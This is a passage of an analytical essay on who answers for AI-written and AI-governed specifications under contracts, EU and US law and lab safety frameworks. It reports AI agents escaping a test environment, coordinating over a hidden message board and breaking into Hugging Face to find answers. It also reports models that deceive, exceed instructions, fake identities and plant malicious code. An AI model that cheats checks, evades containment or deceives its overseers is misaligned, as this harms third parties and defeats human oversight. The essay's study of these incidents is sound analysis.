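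The analogy holds fairly well as long as an outside company runs the coding agent. An agent can't make a contract, give a warranty or pay damages, so the law treats the company as the builder, much as it would if the company had used any other tool. If the hospital's own staff run the agent, the hospital is both the customer and the builder. The only other business it could try to hold responsible is the model's supplier, probably under standard terms that the hospital had no chance to negotiate.

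The older rules are harder to apply to communication, because they assume a builder who can notice a problem and say so. Spearin, for example, stopped work and demanded an answer about the sewer. A coding agent that finds a gap in its instructions may instead fill it with a plausible guess and continue, and the customer never learns that there was a decision to make. The company can tell its agent to stop and ask, or have someone review the agent's choices. The control rationale gives the company good reason to do one or the other, since the customer can't see those choices.

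A duty to warn about known dangers also raises the question of what counts as the company's knowledge. Suppose the agent's log records that blank readings will count as normal, and nobody reads the log. The law often treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, but an agent is not an employee. If the log doesn't count as the company's knowledge, the company would be better protected by leaving it unread.

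## Who answers for AI specifications under today's contracts and laws?

The company that used an AI tool or sold the finished system is usually accountable for the specification. Few contracts or statutes assign responsibility according to who wrote it. AI suppliers' terms make the customer responsible for both the instructions and the result. European law puts duties on whoever brings a system to market, which can include a customer who commissioned it. The United States has no general AI liability statute, and state attorneys general are trying to apply older laws to OpenAI.

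### The terms of AI coding tools

A company that runs a coding agent and has to pay for a bad result usually can't recover the money from the agent's supplier, because the supplier's terms of service prevent it. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. The documents generally give users the rights to the output and make them responsible for ensuring that it is correct and lawful. Under OpenAI's terms, users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness". Anthropic's consumer terms put all use at the customer's own risk and cap Anthropic's total liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater. Replit and Cursor require customers to cover the supplier's losses from certain claims. OpenAI offers business customers some protection against claims over output, but not if they ignored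 or switched off the relevant safety features.

A specification is an input to these tools. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), a study of the terms of generative AI services, found that every set it examined made users solely responsible for their inputs too. The terms listed prohibited uses, but none indicated what the service was suitable for. Customers therefore have no promised result to enforce, unlike E.ON, which had one for its 20-year foundations.

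This is harsher on customers than *Spearin*, which holds a builder liable for departing from the plans. A customer who gives a coding agent a flawless specification and gets faulty code back bears the loss, just as if the specification had been wrong. The source of the error can still matter under the customer's other contracts, such as a software company's contract with a hospital.

The terms are easier to defend when the user reads each suggestion before using it and so has a fair chance to reject it. Treude accepts this but thinks the arrangement becomes harder to defend as agents plan and carry out longer changes by themselves. The terms treat whatever the agent does as the user's own act, however little of it the user saw.

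### A duty to check that leaves no record

If users must check the output, someone may later want to know whether they did, and Farrag and Saber looked for evidence that would show this. They archived 121 items, 107 of them distinct documents, including product documentation for four coding tools (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and 18 policy documents from seven companies. They followed a change to a program through nine steps, from assigning the task to deploying the code. For each step, they recorded who may act, who acted, who must check, who bears the consequences and what record remains.

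In two cases, a company's terms and its documentation did not fit together. Cursor's terms, for example, make the user responsible for evaluating the tool's suggestions, but its documentation describes a feature that estimates the risk of a proposed change and automatically approves it if the risk is below a limit the user has set. Farrag and Saber don't regard this as a strict contradiction, since a user can delegate the evaluation and stay responsible for it. But the system records an approval either way, so the record doesn't show whether a person made the judgement.

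The other case is GitHub's. Its documentation describes an autonomous agent that writes code and proposes changes, which a human must then review. Its terms for individual users mention only inputs and outputs, and oblige the user to review, test and validate the output. Farrag and Saber found no such duty in the documents they searched for customers who buy in volume. (A customer might still have the duty under general law.)

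None of the documentation describes a record showing that the user did the required check. GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review, but not whether they approved the change or what they examined. GitHub keeps the entry for 180 days. One GitHub control blocks automated checks on an agent's code until a person clicks a button, but that person can click it without reading the code.

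This finding needs some caution because Farrag and Saber originally made eight narrower claims that something was missing from a company's documentation, and five proved wrong when other people reread the pages. The rereading did support the general claim about records, but the study covers only what companies publish. A careful team may keep better records than its tools provide.

Most teams apparently don't log or audit what their coding agents do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use these agents, and only 41 of 203 reported doing so. About 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code. The most common review method, reported by 63%, was to compare the code with the requirements. The hospital's alert software would have passed that check, which verifies that code meets its requirements but not that the requirements are right.

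The study found little that would count as a sign-off on a specification. The closest thing is the plan an agent writes before it changes code. Claude Code and Cursor can make the agent wait until a person approves the plan, but only if the user chooses that mode. None of the 18 policy documents mentions this approval step. A company that wants to be able to show who approved a specification, and why, has to set up its own process.

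### What the AI Act makes a provider write down

The European Union's AI Act requires such a record for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI that screens job applicants, scores people's credit or triages emergency patients, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must prepare the technical file set out in Annex IV of the Act. The provider must describe the system's general logic, the key design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them, what the system is designed to optimise for, its expected output, and any trade-offs made in meeting the Act's requirements. The provider must also explain why the performance metrics suit the system.

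This is close to a specification with the reasoning attached. The assumptions belong to E, Jackson's term for the facts about the setting. The metrics are the basis for acceptance criteria. A provider could still overlook an assumption, as the hospital's supplier did, but it would have to give its reasons for the choices it knew it was making. This is accountability in Bovens's sense, with the regulator as the forum. Regulators could ask for the file for ten years after the system went on the market, and a provider that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

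The Act is vaguer about which individuals are responsible. "The responsible persons" must sign the test reports, but nobody has to sign the design choices separately. Someone must also sign a declaration that the system complies, but on behalf of the provider, which takes sole responsibility. Article 17 requires the provider to have written procedures for controlling and verifying the design and for testing and validating the system. It also requires an "accountability framework" setting out what managers and other staff are responsible for. A regulator could use this to ask which employee decided what the system should optimise for.

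The company chooses that employee, and Article 17 does not require him or her to understand the setting where people will use the system. As Farrag and Saber note, however, the Act does require a deployer to assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the competence, training and authority for it. In the hospital case, the Act would therefore regulate the choice of who watches the screen more closely than the choice of who decides what it should show.

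The Act can still apply to the organisation that owns a specification, because its definition of a provider includes anyone who has a system developed and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. If a hospital wrote a specification for a high-risk system, hired a builder and used the result under its own name, the hospital would be the provider and would have to produce the file. If the builder marketed the system under its own name, the duties would normally fall on the builder, even if the hospital had written the entire specification.

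Article 25 can transfer the duties to others in the supply chain. Anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modifies one, becomes its provider. So does anyone who changes the intended purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. A clinic that instructed a general-purpose chatbot to triage emergency patients would probably become a provider by writing those instructions. The chatbot's original provider would then have to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of components and tools to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The standard terms that Treude read don't look like such agreements.

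None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but in 2026 the EU postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems on the market before those dates will stay outside the rules until someone significantly changes their design.

The invented hospital's alert software would probably never come under the Act. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and this program adds up points by a fixed rule. It makes no obvious difference that an AI model wrote the program. Coding agents are also outside the high-risk rules, since Farrag and Saber found nothing in the Act's classification that includes them. The Act would therefore regulate neither the coding agent nor the alert software as high-risk, although an AI wrote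 both the specification and the code.

### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The EU's new product liability directive, rather than the AI Act, provides for compensation, and it covers ordinary software as well as AI. Member states have to apply it to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under a directive from 1985, which does not mention software.

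Claimants have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the whole purpose of a product is to prevent harm, the court must take into account any failure to do so. The hospital's alert software fits that description well, and its supplier could not defend the claim merely by showing that the program met its specification.

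The directive treats a company as a manufacturer if it develops a product or has one designed or made. A business that commissions software can therefore be liable together with the company that wrote it, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. The business's liability doesn't depend on who drafted the specification.

Who wrote the specification matters more when a component is involved. A component's maker isn't liable if the defect in the finished product comes from that product's design or from the product manufacturer's instructions. This is the directive's nearest equivalent to the *Spearin* and *Boyle* rules. Suppose a company builds a general-purpose model into a patient monitor and instructs the model to treat blank readings as normal. The model's developer could cite that instruction as a defence. The monitor's manufacturer has no such defence, and it can't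 exclude its liability to the patient by contract.

A model that only wrote the monitor's code is probably not a component, because it isn't part of the finished monitor. The patient would have to argue that the coding tool was itself a defective product and had caused the injury, which seems a difficult case to win. Using the directive against a consultant who wrote only the specification would be harder still, because according to the directive's preamble, information is not a product, and a requirements document looks very much like information. The patient could still sue the consultant for negligence under national law.

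Claimants may benefit most from the new rules on evidence. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the specification and the AI Act file. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose what the court ordered;
- the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred; or
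- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.

Courts must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. A clear record of why it chose a threshold would help, but could also show that the company knew about the danger. Courts will probably have to decide whether an incomplete AI Act file counts as a breach of a safety requirement.

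The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. Companies can't claim under it. It also excludes purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination, which seem to be among the harms that specifications for high-risk AI are most likely to cause. For example, someone unfairly rejected by a badly specified recruitment system would get nothing.

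In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that could, in principle, have helped someone sue a careless author of a specification. The directive would have made evidence about high-risk systems easier to get and, under certain conditions, allowed courts to presume that the defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the file, objected to the withdrawal. Industry groups thought the AI Act and the new product rules were enough.

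Some people who want new liability rules favor an alternative to the old proposal. In a 2025 study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator responsible. The victim would then know whom to sue. But that operator may have had no say in the specification, and would have to recover the damages it paid from whoever did. If the responsible party was an AI supplier with terms like those Treude examined, the operator might recover very little.

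### Liability proposals in the United States

The Trump administration prefers to leave AI companies subject to liability rather than write new rules for them. In its legislative recommendations of March 2026, it asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. But it also proposed limiting that liability by stopping states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Relying on liability requires courts to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, without anything like a building code to guide them.

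Several proposals in Congress would assign liability more explicitly. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let injured people sue developers over unreasonably designed AI products. A deployer that substantially modified or intentionally misused a system could be liable as if it were the developer. The bill would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. A specification could count as a design defect under the bill, but the defendant would still be the company.

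Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, is the one that deals with specifications directly. It would protect developers from lawsuits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors use their systems. To qualify, a developer would have to publish its model's specification (the instructions that shape how the model behaves) and information about the model's testing and limits. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. Publishing the specification would help professionals judge the systems they use. But this is transparency in Bovens's sense, and in return the developer would no longer have to defend the specification in court, one of the few forums that could impose consequences.

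A newer discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). Congress has passed none of these proposals, and the two Senate bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 shows why unintended actions against third parties have become a concern. While OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, its AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent had to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Some agents that got stuck found ways to communicate with one another, reached the internet and looked for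 the answers elsewhere.

The tasks OpenAI gave the agents were part of the cause. None of its models had ever correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident were among those 198. OpenAI now lists difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the causes. This was an error in the specification, because anyone who faithfully followed it when setting up the exercise would have created the same problem.

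The agents also got the acceptance criterion wrong. The published version of the test checked both the answer and whether the agent had found it by the intended method, but OpenAI's version checked only the answer. Most agents had already got the answer by cheating, but their written reasoning shows they expected the stricter check. In many cases, they kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy a check that OpenAI was not using.

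The isolation failure is harder to classify. OpenAI intended to cut many of the agents off from the internet and from one another, but it gave them access to an internal server for installing software packages, and that server had its own internet connection. If the engineers built this setup as planned, the plan was wrong.

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. When OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, the people leading the response did not know about the message board or what it meant. They blocked some of the agents' routes, and testing resumed. The company already had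 information that might have stopped the break-in, but the people deciding whether to continue testing did not have all of it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In August, a group of state attorneys general warned OpenAI that it may have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection law (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026)). California's Attorney General sued on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea that rogue AI was to blame and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, failed to follow its own policies, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

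California argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, an old category of legal wrong that covers dangers to the community, and that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing. According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the state wants a court order to stop the harm, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 for each violation. If each loss of control counts as one violation, the penalties would total only about $200,000, but a court could count violations differently. The court order could matter much more because it might require safeguards for future tests.

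OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with mostly public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

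The two sides also differ over how OpenAI found out. California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. According to OpenAI's August account, its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed a break-in. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

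The suit names OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its operating company, plus 100 unnamed defendants, a common device in California that lets a plaintiff add people later. The state doesn't need to separate who specified the models from who built them, because OpenAI chose the tasks, set up the environment and trained the models. The opening of the complaint doesn't single out whoever selected the unsolved tasks. The claim that OpenAI misled the public relies instead on the company's assurances of secure test environments and robust monitoring. If that claim succeeds, OpenAI will be held to a standard it announced itself, much as an oil company must follow its own safety case. But an AI developer, unlike an oil company, could respond by promising less.

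### Florida's suit over ChatGPT's design

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm it attributes to ChatGPT, including suicides and mass shootings. According to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*, the suit includes two counts of negligence and two of product liability, and alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users "hooked into conversations by any means". If that is true, the chatbot was working as intended, and the fault lies in the objective it was given.

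The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for what the state calls reckless and wilful conduct. In October, OpenAI responded to similar suits from several states by saying that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model, as Boone reports. To prove its allegation about the design, Florida will need evidence of what OpenAI's staff were trying to achieve. No federal law requires an American developer to record what a chatbot is designed to optimise for, so the state may have to work this out from internal messages and testimony.

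## Who answers for the rules and release tests of a general-purpose model?

Florida may not have to rely entirely on internal messages, because OpenAI publishes some of its intentions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company's behavioural specification, the Model Spec, commits OpenAI to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. If Florida's allegation is true, OpenAI did not build what it had publicly specified.

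A developer also has to decide how dangerous a model may be before holding it back. It sets many of these acceptance criteria in a safety framework, a document that links a model's abilities to the precautions the company will take. OpenAI and Anthropic each write both documents, judge whether their models meet them, and can change them. Outsiders can read much of this and object to it, but few can overrule the companies' decisions.

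### Rules for behaviour

The Model Spec ranks instructions from OpenAI, from businesses that build on its models, and from users. Users can override many defaults, for example by asking for insults, but nobody outside OpenAI can override the hard rules, such as the ban on helping to make a bomb. Customers therefore make most exceptions themselves, within limits OpenAI sets.

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the rules, and dozens of employees have written parts of them. Final approval rests with "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders". The company says it involves so many people because nobody can keep all of a model's behaviour, its training and the consequences in their head. That is probably true, and many reviewers may catch more mistakes than one would. But OpenAI doesn't identify anyone who could answer for a particular rule, as California expects an engineer in responsible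 charge to answer for their work.

OpenAI calls the Model Spec a tool for transparency and accountability. Publishing it helps people tell whether odd behaviour is a bug or a feature, which is roughly the difference between a building error and a specification error. Public criticism has also led to many changes. In Bovens's terms this is transparency and participation rather than accountability, because the critics can't impose consequences. When training teaches a model to break the Model Spec, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug and adjusts either the model or the document. Sometimes the document is wrong, but if the owner can rewrite a specification to fit the product, a match between them proves little. OpenAI has also released a set of compliance tests, which gives outsiders some chance of noticing if this happens.

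Anthropic's behavioural specification, *Claude's Constitution*, is the "final authority" on the company's vision for its Claude models, and Anthropic aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. The constitution covers the main public models, but Anthropic has some specialised models that don't fully fit it. In the documents it publishes about each model, the company promises to report where Claude's behaviour departs from what Anthropic intended.

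Unlike the Model Spec, the January 2026 edition of Claude's constitution lists its authors, headed by Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith and including several Claude models (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The people who wrote it don't necessarily answer for it, though. Carlsmith gave a talk on writing AI constitutions at Yale Law School that March and took questions, but said he was speaking only for himself, not for Anthropic (Carlsmith, 2026, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic doesn't address who is in charge of changes or must approve them, though he also thinks it is much too early to make the document hard to amend (thezvi, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*).

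### Thresholds for release

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. California now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework. The EU's code of practice calls for signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. In both cases, the company sets its own thresholds.

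Most thresholds describe an ability. One of Anthropic's is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff test a model and make a "holistic judgment" about whether it has reached a new tier of risk. They separately assess the risk that remains after safeguards. If that risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has lowered the risk. The framework contains no procedure for exceptions, although a holistic judgment gives staff a lot of discretion. OpenAI records why it considers the risk acceptable and what might undermine that conclusion, drawing on advice from its internal Safety Advisory Group.

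Several OpenAI executives can propose changes to the framework. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates the framework needs. Material changes go "for oversight" to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for complying with the EU code. OpenAI doesn't state in the framework whether either body can reject a change. It promises to publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days.

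Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is clearer about who decides. Anthropic's experts write a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether its assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members Anthropic (2026) describes as independent of its management and investors. The same two people propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve after consulting the trust. The officer also settles questions about what the policy means.

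The policy has something close to an exception. Anthropic might conclude that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk but want to continue, largely because its own contribution is small compared with that of other companies' models. In that case, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. This is a real check because the people who want the exception can't grant it themselves.

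Outsiders see an edited version of each risk report, while at least 200 employees see the full report. Anthropic must commission an outside review if its models pass a threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. The trust can also request one. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. But the policy doesn't let them stop a release, and their comments may arrive after the company has decided. Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual review of whether it followed its own procedures, which is closer to verification than to validation.

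In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automating research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. METR, reviewing the company's August risk report that month, concluded that Anthropic had understated how much its progress was accelerating. An outsider can therefore contest Anthropic's account in public, which readers of most companies' specifications cannot do.

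Anthropic also sets and publishes its own safety goals and judges whether it has met them. In October it marked one complete ahead of schedule, after comparing what its automated search for ways around its safeguards found with what outside hackers found when offered rewards (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*).

### Commitment 8 of the EU code

Commitment 8 of the EU code concerns who, inside a company, is responsible for managing its models' most serious risks. The European Commission's technology department published a guide to interpreting it in October 2026, DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Companies must allocate four responsibilities and describe the allocation in their safety frameworks:

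- *Risk oversight* means supervising how the company manages risk, which is normally a job for a board. The overseers wouldn't draft an acceptance criterion, but they should be able to ask why it isn't stricter.
- *Risk ownership* means managing the risk. Setting an acceptance criterion fits best here, because whoever manages a risk has to decide how much of it to accept.
- *Risk support and monitoring* means helping the owners and keeping watch on their work. The people doing this might supply test results, or warn that a threshold had become too lenient.
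- *Risk assurance* means checking that the arrangements work and reporting to the overseers. An auditor could find that the company had misapplied its criterion, or that the criterion was inadequate in the first place.

The code doesn't treat setting a criterion as a separate responsibility, so placing it under ownership is an inference. The scheme resembles one that banks have long used, in which managers own the risks their business takes. If an AI company copied the banks closely, the executive who most wants to release a model could also decide how safe it must be. The overseers would need to approve the criterion before the test results showed which criterion would allow the release.

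Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer look like risk owners, with the board and the trust as overseers. The officer also seems to do much of the monitoring, and so partly monitors his or her own decisions. In OpenAI's framework, the Irish board is explicitly responsible for oversight in the EU, but the other three responsibilities have no named holders. The published framework is only a summary of what OpenAI has prepared under the code, so the full version may be more specific.

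Commitment 8 also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, computing power and information. Information may be the most important. When OpenAI's incident team let testing resume before the Hugging Face break-in, the people in charge didn't know about the agents' message board. Commitment 8 might have given them a stronger claim to that information, but it does not specify what level of risk should stop a test.

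### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. It had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within authorised limits and one of reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

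The decision came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI evidently had a criterion and was willing to accept some harm to its business to follow it. Later that autumn it released another model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The criterion is less clear. OpenAI's framework has no pass mark for deception or for exceeding instructions, and most of its tiers for loss of control are still "exploratory". Those tiers also concern capabilities, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it tended to behave. The Model Spec covers how a model should behave but sets no limit on how often it may misbehave and still be released. Outsiders can't tell from these documents whether OpenAI set the criterion before testing or decided after seeing the results that they were bad enough to fail the model.

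If the standard was simply the previous model's performance, it may have been too low. On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. In the simulations, it created fake identities to deceive developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so the results may not carry over to real use. But if each model only has to be no worse than the last, any such fault would be acceptable in the next release.

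The journalist Jasper Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thinks OpenAI deserves credit for the decision but should never have been the one making it. He points out that OpenAI has repeatedly failed to contain its own models, and that it apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials its agents had accessed government medical data. He also objects more generally that any AI company profits from having the best model on the market. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, a rival may use the delay to get ahead. He expects some people to dismiss the announcement as publicity, but notes that investors have been reacting badly to safety concerns, which makes that explanation less convincing.

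### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) makes a similar public commitment not to "train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks below acceptable levels.

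On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with a third version. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and doesn't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It must still explain in its risk reports whether it thinks a model's benefits justify the risks. The old policy had an acceptance criterion, at least on paper, and much of what replaced it is a duty to give reasons.

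Anthropic argues that public safety depends on every developer, so a pause by one company could make matters worse. The developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the more careful company would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledged this situation had not yet arisen. It told the press that its decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation (Firstpost). One of its board members wrote that the new system avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

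Anthropic has kept a commitment to delay as necessary until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind and has, or will soon have, a model that passes the research-automation threshold. In a close race, it would seldom have that evidence. The company also clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but it never needed a policy to do that.

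Many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its word, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless. In November, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision as one reason (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026).

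The timing makes the criticism harder to dismiss. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had judged that its newest model had not crossed a research-automation threshold in the old policy. In its log of the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) admits that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". This doesn't show that Anthropic rewrote the policy to escape the threshold, and its argument about competitors doesn't depend on the timing. But a promise to stop is most useful when the company has a lot to lose by stopping, which is also when it has the strongest reason to change the promise.

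The log contains a much smaller example from 2024. Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushed tests would be worse. The explanation is reasonable, and the company disclosed the lapse voluntarily, but nobody outside the company had to agree to the new deadline.

### The case against sole ownership

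Anthropic's reason for dropping its commitment is also a strong argument against letting developers own these criteria alone. If a company can't keep a strict standard while its rivals keep looser ones, someone else has to set a standard for all of them. A structural engineer has less to fear from a competitor who would accept weaker connections, because the building code applies to both. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. In November, its chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

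The people exposed to the risk have no say in how much of it is acceptable. In OpenAI's framework, severe harm includes, for example, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but there is no figure for how likely such a harm may be before the company must hold a model back. Someone at OpenAI has to set that threshold, at least implicitly, for people who may never use its products.

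The usual reply, that developers know their models best, is true, and Anthropic notes that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing reports like its own. But knowing how a model works doesn't settle how much danger the public should accept. OpenAI explains why clever models still need written rules: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". That applies to the engineers who build them too. Britain's offshore regulator judges safety cases even though it knows each platform less well than the operator does.

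Speed is a more serious problem. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and OpenAI tries to keep the Model Spec no more than about three months ahead of its models' behaviour. A regulator that had to approve every change of wording would soon fall behind, and might leave a bad test in place long after the developer had found a better one. This is a good reason to let developers change their tests quickly, but a much weaker reason to let them lower the required level of safety just as quickly. An outside body could set that level without choosing the tests.

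It may be too early to write that level down. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is. A regulator that fixed a number now might choose one that nobody can measure. But for some dangers, the companies' criteria have begun to converge. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a threshold for models that help people with basic technical training to produce known chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI asks whether the help is "meaningful" compared with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic asks whether the model can "significantly help". An outside body could start by defining how much help counts as meaningful or significant.

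## What changes when an AI writes the specification?

Claude's constitution lists several Claude models among its authors. Most AI-written specifications are more ordinary, like the one the hospital manager signed, but they all weaken an assumption behind the older schemes. An engineer's seal, a safety case and a builder's promise are worth something because somebody has thought about what the document says, which may not be true when a model writes the draft.

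Models now draft specifications for small, clearly described programs quite well. But their remaining mistakes tend to be in clauses that a checker is also likely to get wrong, whether the checker is another model or the person who signs.

### From one sentence to a full set of documents

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who types "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the user might want [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], without any number that appeared more than once. A human programmer would probably ask which. A model tends to choose the more likely reading, and can then use it to write a requirement ("the output contains each number once"), an acceptance criterion, a dozen tests and the code. If the user wanted [1, 3, 4], all of these are wrong, but they are consistent with one another and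 the software passes every test. The hospital's specification and tests were consistent in the same way, because both came from the same notes.

One response is to make the specification more precise. Lahiri describes a scale that rises from individual tests to assertions, which are conditions that a program checks as it runs. Further up are formal specifications in a logical language, which software can compare with the code for every possible input. Greater precision removes ambiguity, but it doesn't show that the specification matches what the user wanted. Lahiri holds that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

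Most of the research on AI-written specifications concerns formal ones, because a machine can check them. The tasks in these studies are short programming exercises with clear descriptions. Models probably do worse on a hospital's requirements, which nobody has clarified in advance.

### How faithful are the drafts?

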